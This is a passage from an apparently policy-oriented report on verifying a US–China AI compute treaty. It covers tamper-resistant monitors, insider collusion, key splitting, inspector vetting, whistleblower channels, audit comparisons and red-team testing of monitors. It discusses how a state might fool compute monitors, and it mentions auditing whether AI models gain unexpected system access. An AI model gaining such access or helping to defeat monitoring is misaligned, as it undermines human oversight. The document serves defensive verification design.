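safe amount falls below the amount needed. Suppose a verifier needs 40 days of records to be confident of compliance, and the prover can safely hand over 60. If better analysis halves both numbers, to 20 and 30, a deal is still possible. If it cuts the need only to 30 and the safe amount to 25, a deal is no longer possible. Daley shows that better analysis could prevent an agreement, but does not measure either effect, so we can't tell from this work how likely that is.

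The argument is strongest when the verifier receives raw data. A power meter that sends a 16-bit reading every second gives American analysts about 1.4 million bits a day, and future AI systems may find things in that data that nobody expects now. If the meter instead feeds a device that both sides have vetted, and the device reports one bit a day, its reports can reveal at most 365 bits a year, however good the analysts become. The two governments can put better AI inside the device to catch more violations without raising that limit. The raw signals from UNSCOM's listening devices, by contrast, went to the United States, and American officials decided what the inspectors would see.

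Daley proposes a similar remedy called "filterability", which requires that the evidence of compliance be separable from everything else and that the inspected state be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that nobody knows whether this would work against a state.

Vetted hardware would weaken the feedback loop but not end it. The other side would still receive chip inventories and reports of planned runs, and an alarm would still bring inspectors to the building. A treaty also couldn't limit what intelligence agencies infer from satellites and spies. Each improvement to the AI inside the device would be new software that China had to certify and the United States had to authenticate. That is manageable for a rule that compares a meter reading with a fixed number, but nobody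 yet knows how to show that a large neural network contains no back door.

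## Guarding against insiders and collusion

Sealed monitors, jointly signed records and randomly chosen devices all depend on the people who handle them. In the running example, some Chinese engineers might act as *accomplices* and help their government cheat by forging a log or opening a monitor. Others might become *informants* and tell the Americans about the cheating. Either government could also recruit an inspector, or a supplier of the monitoring equipment, to overlook a violation, steal a secret or plant evidence. A precaution against one of these dangers can make another worse. If China lets only 12 people into a server room, an American agent will find it harder to get in, but only those 12 people can report what happens there.

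### When trusted staff fail

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from nuclear plants, banks and intelligence agencies. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Screening did not stop Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 after working there for many years. Hiring more guards is not enough either, because guards committed 41% of the thefts in one database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

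Insiders also know when a safeguard is weak. At one Russian institute, staff leaving a vault had to pass two radiation monitors. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive monitor, so the institute switched it off that day and relied on the other. Everyone who worked there knew that a theft would be easiest on a Thursday. A clerk who knew when a power monitor was due for repair could help China in the same way.

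### Two people who answer to one government

The usual defence is *separation of duties*, dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) lists it as a standard practice. Under the *two-person rule*, two authorised people must act together, for example to open a vault. As with two proof systems, adding the second person greatly reduces the risk if the two people are independent.

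A rule that requires two people to act together may fail if both are coerced or if they collude. The vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, thieves in 2004 kidnapped two managers' families, forced the managers to cooperate and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Groups of insiders accounted for about 10% of the crimes in one database, yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a conspiracy of several insiders as a highly credible threat.

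A government can defeat a two-person rule by giving both people the same order. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Beijing decides to cheat, and a false log needs the signatures of a company engineer, a ministry auditor and a police officer. The chance that all three sign is still close to 5%, because they all answer to Beijing. Managers who collude against a company's auditors pose a similar problem. The two-person rule still protects China from thieves among its own staff, and each extra signature adds a person who might reveal the cheating.

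### Splitting a key across nations

Duties must be split between people who answer to different governments. Suppose China's data centres encrypt their detailed records, and inspectors may open them only after an alarm. Neither government should hold the key alone, because the United States could then read the records at any time, and China could refuse to open them.

Instead, the two sides can divide the key into five shares, any three of which are enough to use it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one other point on the curve. Any three holders can work out the parabola from their points, and so find the key. Two holders together learn nothing about the key, because a parabola through their two points could cross the axis at any height.

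A bloc can act alone if it holds as many shares as the rule requires. It can block everyone else if the shares outside the bloc are too few:

| Shares required | Shares a bloc needs to act alone | Shares a bloc needs to block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

When opening the records requires three of the five shares, a bloc may hold at most two. If the United States and China hold two each and a neutral country holds one, neither rival can open the records alone or keep them closed alone, but whichever recruits the neutral holder gains control of the key. If the United States, China and three neutral countries hold one share each, China has to recruit two of the three neutral holders. If it has a 10% chance with each, independently, its chance of gaining control is 2.8%, compared with 10% when there is only one neutral holder.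 The drawback is that the three neutral countries could together open the records against the wishes of both rivals. The designers also have to count allies together, because if two of the "neutral" countries would follow Washington, its bloc already holds three shares.

Software updates to a monitor need the approval of both governments. To ensure this, each rival holds two shares, a neutral country holds one, and an update requires four of the five. Either rival and the neutral country together have only three shares, so they cannot approve an update without the other rival.

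The five holders should create the key jointly, because anyone who made it alone would know it. They should also use a method that never assembles the key in one place. Otherwise, whoever controls the computer that combines the shares could copy the key.

### Choosing the inspectors

In most agreements between two countries, each side sends its own people to inspect the other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Treaties with more members used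 an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

American inspectors have a reason to report Chinese cheating, but China could easily see them as spies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political, and they recommend a purpose-built inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members. Its staff would come from many countries, any of which might try to recruit them as agents. An inspectorate that borrows its staff from governments is especially exposed to this, as UNSCOM's experience in Iraq showed.

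Existing inspectorates let the inspected state object to individual inspectors. The IAEA needs a state's consent to assign an inspector there, and its board can take up repeated refusals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to reject names on the list of inspectors. Once notified of an inspection, it can no longer have a listed inspector removed from the team. When one member demands an inspection of another, no citizen of either country may join the team.

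Vetoes keep out suspected spies, but they can also remove the most capable inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran.

Suppose China has secretly recruited five of an inspectorate's 100 inspectors, and the inspectorate draws teams of four by lot. About 19% of teams will include at least one recruit, but only one in 784,000 will consist entirely of recruits. If China then vetoes 60 of the honest inspectors, those chances rise to 43% and one in 18,000. The treaty should therefore limit vetoes and let any inspector file a separate report, so that one honest member is enough to expose a violation. Having an honest member on the team does not protect secrets, because a single recruit may be enough to steal one.

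Rotating inspectors gives a host less time to win one over. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the chemical weapons treaty, limits inspectors to seven years in the job. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this limit drives out expertise. They expect an AI inspectorate to have even more trouble keeping staff, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for one of those companies might also go easy on it, so a treaty could require a waiting period between the two jobs.

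Recomputation can also use several laboratories, with two teams in different countries rerunning the same sample of work. As with key shares, two laboratories in allied countries may not be independent. China also takes on more risk with each laboratory that receives its data.

A recruited official could also decide not to order an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual readings should trigger inspections automatically. Their main reason is that countries have been unwilling to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally, but the rule would also leave a recruited official less to decide.

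### How long many people can keep a secret

If each of N people has a probability p of revealing a secret in a given year, and they act independently, then

P(at least one leak in a year) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three American scandals:

- The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme involved at most 30,000 people and came to light after about six years.
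- The Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, involved at most 6,700 people and lasted 25 years after an effective treatment existed.
- The FBI's use of unsound forensic methods involved about 500 people and came to light after six years.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. This gives values of p from about 4 in a million for PRISM to 245 in a million for the FBI. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the equations for groups that shrink over time, but the estimates of p did not change.

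The table applies these two values to groups of different sizes. Two of the sizes come from Baker and colleagues, who counted the contributors named in the technical reports on leading AI models. Over five years, the exponent is 5N.

| People who know | One year, low p | One year, high p | Five years, low p | Five years, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 0.1% | 7% | 0.6% | 30% |
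| 1,254 (Gemini) | 0.5% | 26% | 2.5% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 91% | 18% | Over 99.9% |

A leak would be unlikely to reveal the thousand-chip cluster to a verifier. If 50 people prepared and ran it over three months, the chance of a leak would be about 0.3% even with the high value of p. Leaks are a more serious threat to a large programme that has to stay secret for years.

The estimates of p are also very uncertain. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, because nobody can count those that stayed secret. This makes p too high. Grimes also counted nearly everyone in an institution as if they knew the secret, which makes p too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, its p would be 100 times higher. Nobody knows which of these two errors is larger.

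A government can reduce N by dividing the work so that few people understand its purpose. Engineers could maintain a cluster without knowing that anyone was training a forbidden model on it. Even so, someone outside the plot may discover it. According to Hagen, the philosopher M Dentith observed that none of the people who exposed Grimes's three cases had taken part in the wrongdoing. A verifier should therefore try to hear from a wide range of employees, including those with no obvious connection to AI training.

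The formula also wrongly assumes that people leak independently. Suppose 10,000 people share a secret and the high value of p applies, so the chance of a leak within a year is 91%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the government controls them so tightly that nobody can leak, and otherwise p is twice as high. The average p is the same, but the chance of a leak falls to about 50%. Adding more people would hardly raise it, because under tight control, fear of the same police would silence them too.

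Pigden, another philosopher, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little by leaving and gain a large reward, according to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*. A state that can imprison informants or threaten their families makes leaving much more dangerous. An estimate of p from American scandals may therefore be too high for such a state. The Soviet Union, for instance, kept a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff largely secret until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

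### The technician from Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu worked at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985. He secretly took about 60 photographs there and gave them to the Sunday Times. The newspaper's *Revealed* (1986) described a plutonium extraction plant that had operated for two decades beneath a little-used building. Inspections in the 1960s had not found it. Experts the newspaper consulted calculated that Israel had built 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the earlier estimates.

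People believed Vanunu because he brought evidence that others could check. Reporters questioned him for four weeks. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, examined his photographs, and the British nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby interviewed him about the plant's processes. Many informants have no such evidence, and Hagen notes that even confessions often fail to settle whether a conspiracy existed.

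An informant such as Vanunu may know that a violation exists without knowing how large it is. Glaser and Miller (2011), in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, found that the output he described would require a reactor power of about 140 megawatts. Others doubt that figure because reaching it would have required Israel to rebuild much of a reactor that probably started at around 40 megawatts. Vanunu also said the site enriched uranium, but he had no access to that part of it.

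The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, reports Vanunu's figure of 2,700 employees at Dimona. If all of them knew the secret for 20 years, the formula gives a 20% chance of a leak with the low value of p and near certainty with the high one. The details stayed secret for so long that the low value fits better, although many of the staff probably knew only part of the secret.

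The disclosure came about 20 years after production began, far too late to prevent Israel from building an arsenal. Before the article appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Italy, drugged him and took him to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

### Giving informants a safe way to speak

Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement include protections for informants. Ordinary tools for private communication may not be enough, because a state can watch an employee through a camera or tamper with the employee's computer. They suggest that employees talk to the verifier in person, in a building that the verifier secures. If only informants went there, the police could identify them by watching the door. The agreement would therefore require China to send many relevant employees at regular intervals, and every visit would last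 equally long, whether or not the visitor had anything to report.

China might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier can check the visitors against published research and social media, test whether they know what their jobs require, and judge whether the number of staff is plausible. An impostor could also reveal the deception.

An employee may know something that contradicts China's declarations without realising it. Baker and colleagues describe a way to let employees check the declarations without showing them to the verifier. China puts the declarations on a computer, and the employee reads the relevant parts while a representative of each government supervises without seeing the screen. The verifier sees only a cryptographic fingerprint, which confirms that these are the same declarations China made elsewhere. The employee can then report anything in them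 that contradicts what they know.

Rewards and the offer of asylum could encourage people to speak. The verifier can discourage false accusations by paying only for reports that it confirms independently. Both governments would agree in advance what employees may disclose, so that the visits are not used to steal trade secrets. China could ask its employees afterwards whether the Americans had pressed them for more.

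In interviews, the verifier questions employees who have not volunteered information. Accomplices who agree on a false story may contradict one another over details they did not rehearse. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

The private building protects the conversation, but what inspectors do afterward can still expose the informant. If only 12 people knew about a hidden cluster and inspectors went straight to it, Beijing would have 12 suspects. The verifier could visit several other sites first, but if the training run lasts only 12 days, it may not have time. Asylum helps an informant who can leave the country, but not necessarily the relatives who stay behind.

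Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective they would be, because a state could choose a small, loyal group and monitor it. That caution seems right for the thousand-chip cluster, which needs few people. Both measures could be more useful against a violation that needs rare skills, such as tampering with monitoring chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students. A verifier might be able to identify most people in such a small field and offer each a private interview.

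Automation will reduce the number of possible informants. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a state may need fewer engineers for a secret training run, though it would still need people to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it.

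## How the standard of a financial audit compares

Financial auditors also check a party that keeps its own records, employs most of the witnesses and may be lying. Under some recent AI proposals, outside auditors would check how companies use their chips. But an audit provides a weaker guarantee than soundness, and it relies on courts, banks and police that a state under inspection could control.

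### What auditors promise

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of *material* misstatement, meaning any error or fraud that could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, requires *reasonable assurance*, which it defines as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance", without giving a number for "high". Auditors use professional judgement to decide when they have enough evidence, and most of that evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

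American rules are similar. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its *AS 2401* says that even a properly planned and performed audit may miss fraud. Federal law requires every audit to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts, according to the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. An auditor can therefore follow all the rules and still approve false accounts. Soundness is stricter because it limits how often a violator passes, no matter how carefully the verifier worked.

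Materiality in an audit corresponds to military significance in a treaty, but it does not depend only on size. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2025), the new international standard on fraud, treats even a small fraud by senior managers as ordinarily material, partly because it casts doubt on the people responsible for the company's controls. Washington would have a similar reason to worry about a small violation that Beijing had ordered. The standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB, the board that sets these standards, presented the revision as a response to worldwide scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud.

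### The audit risk model

Auditors often plan their work with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that the accounts would contain a material misstatement if the company had no controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own controls would fail to prevent or correct it. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it. IFAC treats assessing these risks as a matter of judgement, and using a mathematical model is optional.

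Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. The detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If a material fraud would make 1% of the company's invoices false, the auditor needs to check about 207 at random. If the auditor lowers the inherent risk to 20% because the company has a good reputation, the detection risk can rise to 50% and checking 69 invoices is enough, but a dishonest company with that reputation would pass half the time.

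The 5% is the chance that the accounts are wrong *and* the auditor misses it. A treaty's false-accept rate β is the chance of a miss when there is a violation, which corresponds to detection risk alone. To get the same protection from the audit formula, a treaty verifier would have to set the other two risks to 100%, which means checking about 299 items instead of 69. Setting control risk to 100% is realistic, because Beijing could switch off any control it runs. Assuming a low inherent risk would also be a mistake, since a state could behave well for years to earn lighter inspections.

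Multiplying the three risks can mislead even in a company. The IAASB warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees, because managers can alter the records and override the controls. Managers can therefore make both the company's controls and the auditor's tests fail.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. IFAC calls the risk of wrongly declaring accounts misstated "ordinarily insignificant". An honest company has every reason to clear up an auditor's doubts by producing more documents, but an honest state may refuse to produce them in order to protect military secrets. A treaty therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

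### Forged documents and false witnesses

Audits rarely involve checking whether documents are genuine, and the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts at it. Auditors also have no legal power of search. They must investigate further if something leads them to believe a document may be forged, and the IAASB's revised standard keeps this duty. But good forgeries may give them no reason for doubt, and collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. One of the PCAOB's examples is a false confirmation from an outside party working with the company's managers.

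### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018 and was worth about €24 billion at its peak. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Much of Wirecard's reported profit supposedly came from partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which handled payments in places where Wirecard had no licence. The proceeds supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee in Asia held on Wirecard's behalf.

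An auditor normally confirms such balances by asking the bank directly. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not done this from 2016 to 2018 with OCBC, the Singapore bank where much of the money was supposed to be. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Singapore later prosecuted the head of the trustee firm for letters that falsely confirmed the balances.

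The fraud began to be exposed after a lawyer at Wirecard's Singapore office passed documents to the Financial Times, which reported suspected forgery at that office in early 2019. That October, the newspaper published more documents suggesting that much of the business with the partner companies was invented. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify about €1 billion of the money in trust.

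By then, a new trustee in Manila was supposedly keeping the money at two Philippine banks, BDO and BPI. In June both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents listing its balances were false. BDO said that one of its marketing officers appeared to have fabricated a certificate, and BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on another document. On 18 June, Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets. Four days later it admitted that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

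Asking OCBC directly could have exposed the fraud years earlier, even if, as EY said, it was elaborate and involved people around the world. The Philippine documents were harder to detect because employees of real banks had apparently helped produce them, and the forgeries were exposed only when the banks disowned them.

Everyone who helped expose Wirecard was beyond its control: a lawyer who had left the company, a foreign newspaper, a second accounting firm and two foreign banks. In February 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The regulator was mistaken about Wirecard, but it was not an accomplice. A state hiding its own violation could have arrested the lawyer and told domestic banks what to write.

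### Audits and treaties side by side

| | Audit of a company | Verification of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the checker? | The company's shareholders or board appoint the auditor, and the company pays | A rival state sends and pays its own inspectors, or the treaty's members fund an inspectorate |
| Can anyone compel evidence? | The auditor cannot, but courts and regulators can | Only with the state's consent |
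| Are there independent witnesses? | Usually, including banks, customers and suppliers | Mainly foreign ones, since the state can direct its own banks and companies |
| What does a miss cost? | Investors and lenders lose money, and may sue | The rival may lose its security, with no court to compensate it |
| Who controls the police and the chipmakers? | Not the company | The state, for those on its territory |

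The treaty verifier has only one advantage over a financial auditor. An auditor that accuses its client may lose the client, whereas American inspectors have no such reason to overlook Chinese cheating, although they may instead be too quick to allege it.

The power to compel evidence matters even if nobody uses it, because a company that refuses its auditor's request knows it may end up in court. A foreign government can block that power, as China did for more than a decade by not allowing the PCAOB to fully inspect Chinese accounting firms whose clients sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those clients from American exchanges, and in August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on access. China had risked losing its companies' access to American investors' money. An AI agreement would need to offer Beijing a similarly valuable benefit that Washington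 could withdraw.

### What a treaty can borrow

Audit sampling applies directly to verification between states. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines it as testing less than 100% of the items in a group to evaluate the whole group, which is also the purpose of recomputing random chip-hours. Audit methods for counting stock are useful too. The PCAOB suggests arriving unannounced, counting the stock at every location on the same date, and checking whether boxes are stacked in hollow squares to make a pile look bigger. If inspectors counted chips at two Chinese data centres on different days, China could truck 1,000 H100s from one to the other overnight and have them counted twice, concealing the diversion of 1,000 others to a hidden cluster. A server case can also be empty, so inspectors should have the chips run a computation during the count.

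Auditors keep *working papers*, a record of their tests and reasoning. IFAC requires these to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand its main judgements. A treaty verifier should meet the same standard, so that experts from a third country can check an accusation before their government supports it.

The audit practice of outside confirmation is worth adopting where an independent party can confirm the figures. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could confirm how many chips it had shipped for Chinese customers, much as a bank confirms a balance. The Wirecard fraud shows why the verifier should ask TSMC directly rather than accept copies from Beijing, and why more than one TSMC official should confirm the figures. No independent party can confirm the number of chips made in China's own factories, so the verifier would need its own inspectors at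 the factory gate.

Tips are harder to carry over from financial audits to verification between states. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* calls information from the public an important source for its inspectors, but people who report on a company can usually go to the police for protection, unlike those who report on their own government.

### Audited disclosures of computing power

In November 2026 two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that wants companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI, proposed applying audits to computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a baseline method in four steps:

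1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip, the hours used and the data.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and estimates how much capacity was idle. AI systems and staff sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
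4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research and development that makes AI more capable, and 19% on serving customers. A company that had promised to slow down could then show that the share spent on this research and development had fallen.

The disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not make AI more capable, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it uses. If a tenth of that computing power went to forbidden work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of that work. If the share were 1%, the chance would be only 26%. Like any sample of log entries, it would miss jobs that are missing from the log.

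*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the auditor the same two tasks as a treaty verifier: checking declared computing power and looking for undeclared computing power. Financial auditors also find it hard to detect what a company hasn't declared. IFAC accepts that auditors can never be certain a company has given them all the relevant information.

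Dean and Larsen do not think the baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. A company could also rent computing power elsewhere, or stretch the definition of permitted work without quite lying. Dean and Larsen estimate that added measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail, so the 6% is best read as a rough design target.

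An error of that size might be acceptable for their purpose. They consider a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable. If the 6% means six percentage points of the total, a company that reported 15% could be using up to 21%, only a third of the 64% in their example. But 6% is far too much for the running example, because a forbidden run of three hours at a large site would take up less than 1% of a two-week reporting period and so fall within the permitted error.

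The proposal also depends on the law. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents, such as financial disclosures, where a false statement brings real liability. Executives might then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves. A Chinese executive who falsified a log on Beijing's orders would have little to fear from a Chinese court. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think their domestic proposals are promising for international use too, but acknowledge that some details would have to change.

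*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for rivals that relies much less on an auditor's good faith. It combines network taps with a separate computing environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. The only equipment both sides need to trust is a set of analogue components that both can inspect. For everything else, the design relies on repeated recomputation, cross-checks and physical monitoring until zero-knowledge proofs become practical.

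### What the White House auditors could tell Beijing

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire another kind of external auditor, one "to monitor model safety", by the end of the month. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

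The underlying accord, signed in September, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies choose the auditors, and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the American intelligence agencies, chairs the task force overseeing the accord.

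If Washington offered these audits to Beijing as evidence that it was keeping an AI agreement, Beijing would receive findings on the safety of six companies' models, including whether the models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. The announced commitments do not mention the size of training runs or cover the government's own data centres. Washington could also order a secret training run at one of the companies, classify the work and keep the auditor away from it.

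A clean report would then do little to reassure Beijing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States is cheating. The auditor gives a clean report 99% of the time if the United States is complying and, because the government can hide the evidence, 95% of the time if it is cheating. After a clean report, Beijing's estimate falls only to 9.6%. If the auditor could catch 80% of violations, as it might when a company is cheating without the government's help, the estimate would fall to 2.2%.

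A report of a violation would be more informative, because an auditor chosen and paid by an American company has little reason to invent one. With the same numbers, such a report would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of a violation from 10% to 36%. But Washington could classify that report too, so Beijing could not treat the absence of a report as evidence of compliance.

The audits could still make a later agreement easier to verify. Larsen and Dean argue that regulators could write workable rules faster if companies had already built and tested a system for disclosing their computing power. The same may be true of a treaty. If the companies also gave Beijing commitments to their logs, Chinese inspectors could choose and check their own sample without trusting the companies' auditors.

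## Testing a verification system against people trying to beat it

The detector that measured a GPU's current caught all five disguises it was tested against, but Kimpson designed both the detector and the disguises. A state trying to evade detection would devise its own disguises. Before relying on such a monitor in a Chinese data centre, the United States would want a *red team*, a group with the task and the means to defeat the system, to try to train a model there without triggering the monitor.

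### Setting up the test

An ordinary security review is a poor substitute for testing by people who are trying to beat the system. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, complain that such reviews too often just justify the status quo. They belonged to a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that broke security devices to improve them, and they recommend using hackers, tinkerers and troublemakers as testers. They also warn against copying the methods that protect a country's own nuclear material from thieves, because under a treaty the suspected cheater is a state on its own territory.

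The red team should therefore have most of what China would have. Its members should not work for the monitor's designers, and they need the full design, several monitors to take apart and a realistic budget. A team of ten with $1 million and a few months would match the criminal group on RAND's scale. If that team beats the monitor, China could too, but Washington would learn little from the team's failure about an opponent that could spend a thousand times as much.

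The monitor should run on working chips in a real building and send its alarms to inspectors on ordinary shifts. On some days the red team trains a forbidden model, and on others the site does only permitted work. The inspectors don't know which days are which or how many of each to expect. Without days of permitted work, a monitor that raised the alarm every day would get a perfect score. Some of those days should include a power cut or an unfamiliar model, because false alarms are most likely then. The organisers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a catch, so that if the United States needs to stop a 12-day training run, for example, an alarm on day 13 is recorded as a miss.

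### When every attack fails

Suppose the red team makes n independent attempts and the monitor catches them all. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is above about 20

| Attempts, all caught | Upper bound on the success rate |
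|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a system runs for 60 days without an alarm while no one is cheating, its false alarm rate is probably below 5% a day, which could still mean up to about 18 false alarms a year.

A test of this size would take about two years if its sixty full-length runs, each lasting 12 days, ran one after another on a cluster of 1,000 H100s. The attempts also have to be independent. If all sixty target one monitor in one building, any quirk of that monitor could affect every result, so it is better to spread them over several sites and teams.

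As with Kimpson's five disguises, the bound covers only the methods the red team tried. If a new method works, China would use only that one, no matter how many familiar disguises have failed. Once engineers repair the flaw, the count of attempts should start again, because the earlier attempts tested a different monitor.

Two red teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many ways to cheat remain undiscovered. If each team finds ten and five are on both lists, each has found half of the other's methods, which suggests that each has found about half of all the methods that exist. The total would then be about 20, of which the teams have found 15. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy methods. A state with years to prepare can look for the hard ones.

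### Field Test 34

The United States ran a test with many of these features in 1967. It had offered to move 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000 kg, with each government taking the uranium from weapons it destroyed. Each would have to convince the other that the weapons were real. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how 26 inspectors, almost all serving officers, examined 72 objects on their way to dismantling. Forty were real weapons due for retirement, and 32 were fakes.

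The inspectors worked at four levels of access. Meanwhile, classification specialists counted the secrets on view.

| What inspectors could use | Real weapons called fake | Fakes called real | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view, size and weight | 15% | 97% | 34 |
| Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 10% | 60% | 41 |
| Also photographs and better radiation detectors | 8% | 47% | 60 |
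| Also X-ray images | 5% | 38% | 112 |

At the lowest level, the inspectors were more likely to suspect a real weapon than a fake. They were right 49% of the time, while calling everything real would have been right 56% of the time. They were told to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubt, which kept false alarms down but let more fakes through.

Even the 38% in the last row probably overstates how well inspectors would do, because a state would build only one of the four types of fake that the testers built. The testers expected that type to pass at every level of access and each of the other three to fail at a different level.

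After the field test, five teams of specialists from the weapons laboratories judged the same objects on paper. They got every answer right only when their information covered the full disassembly of the weapon, which would also have revealed its design. The agency calculated that a specially built plant could cut the number of secrets exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one, but inspectors with that access would still have been mostly guessing.

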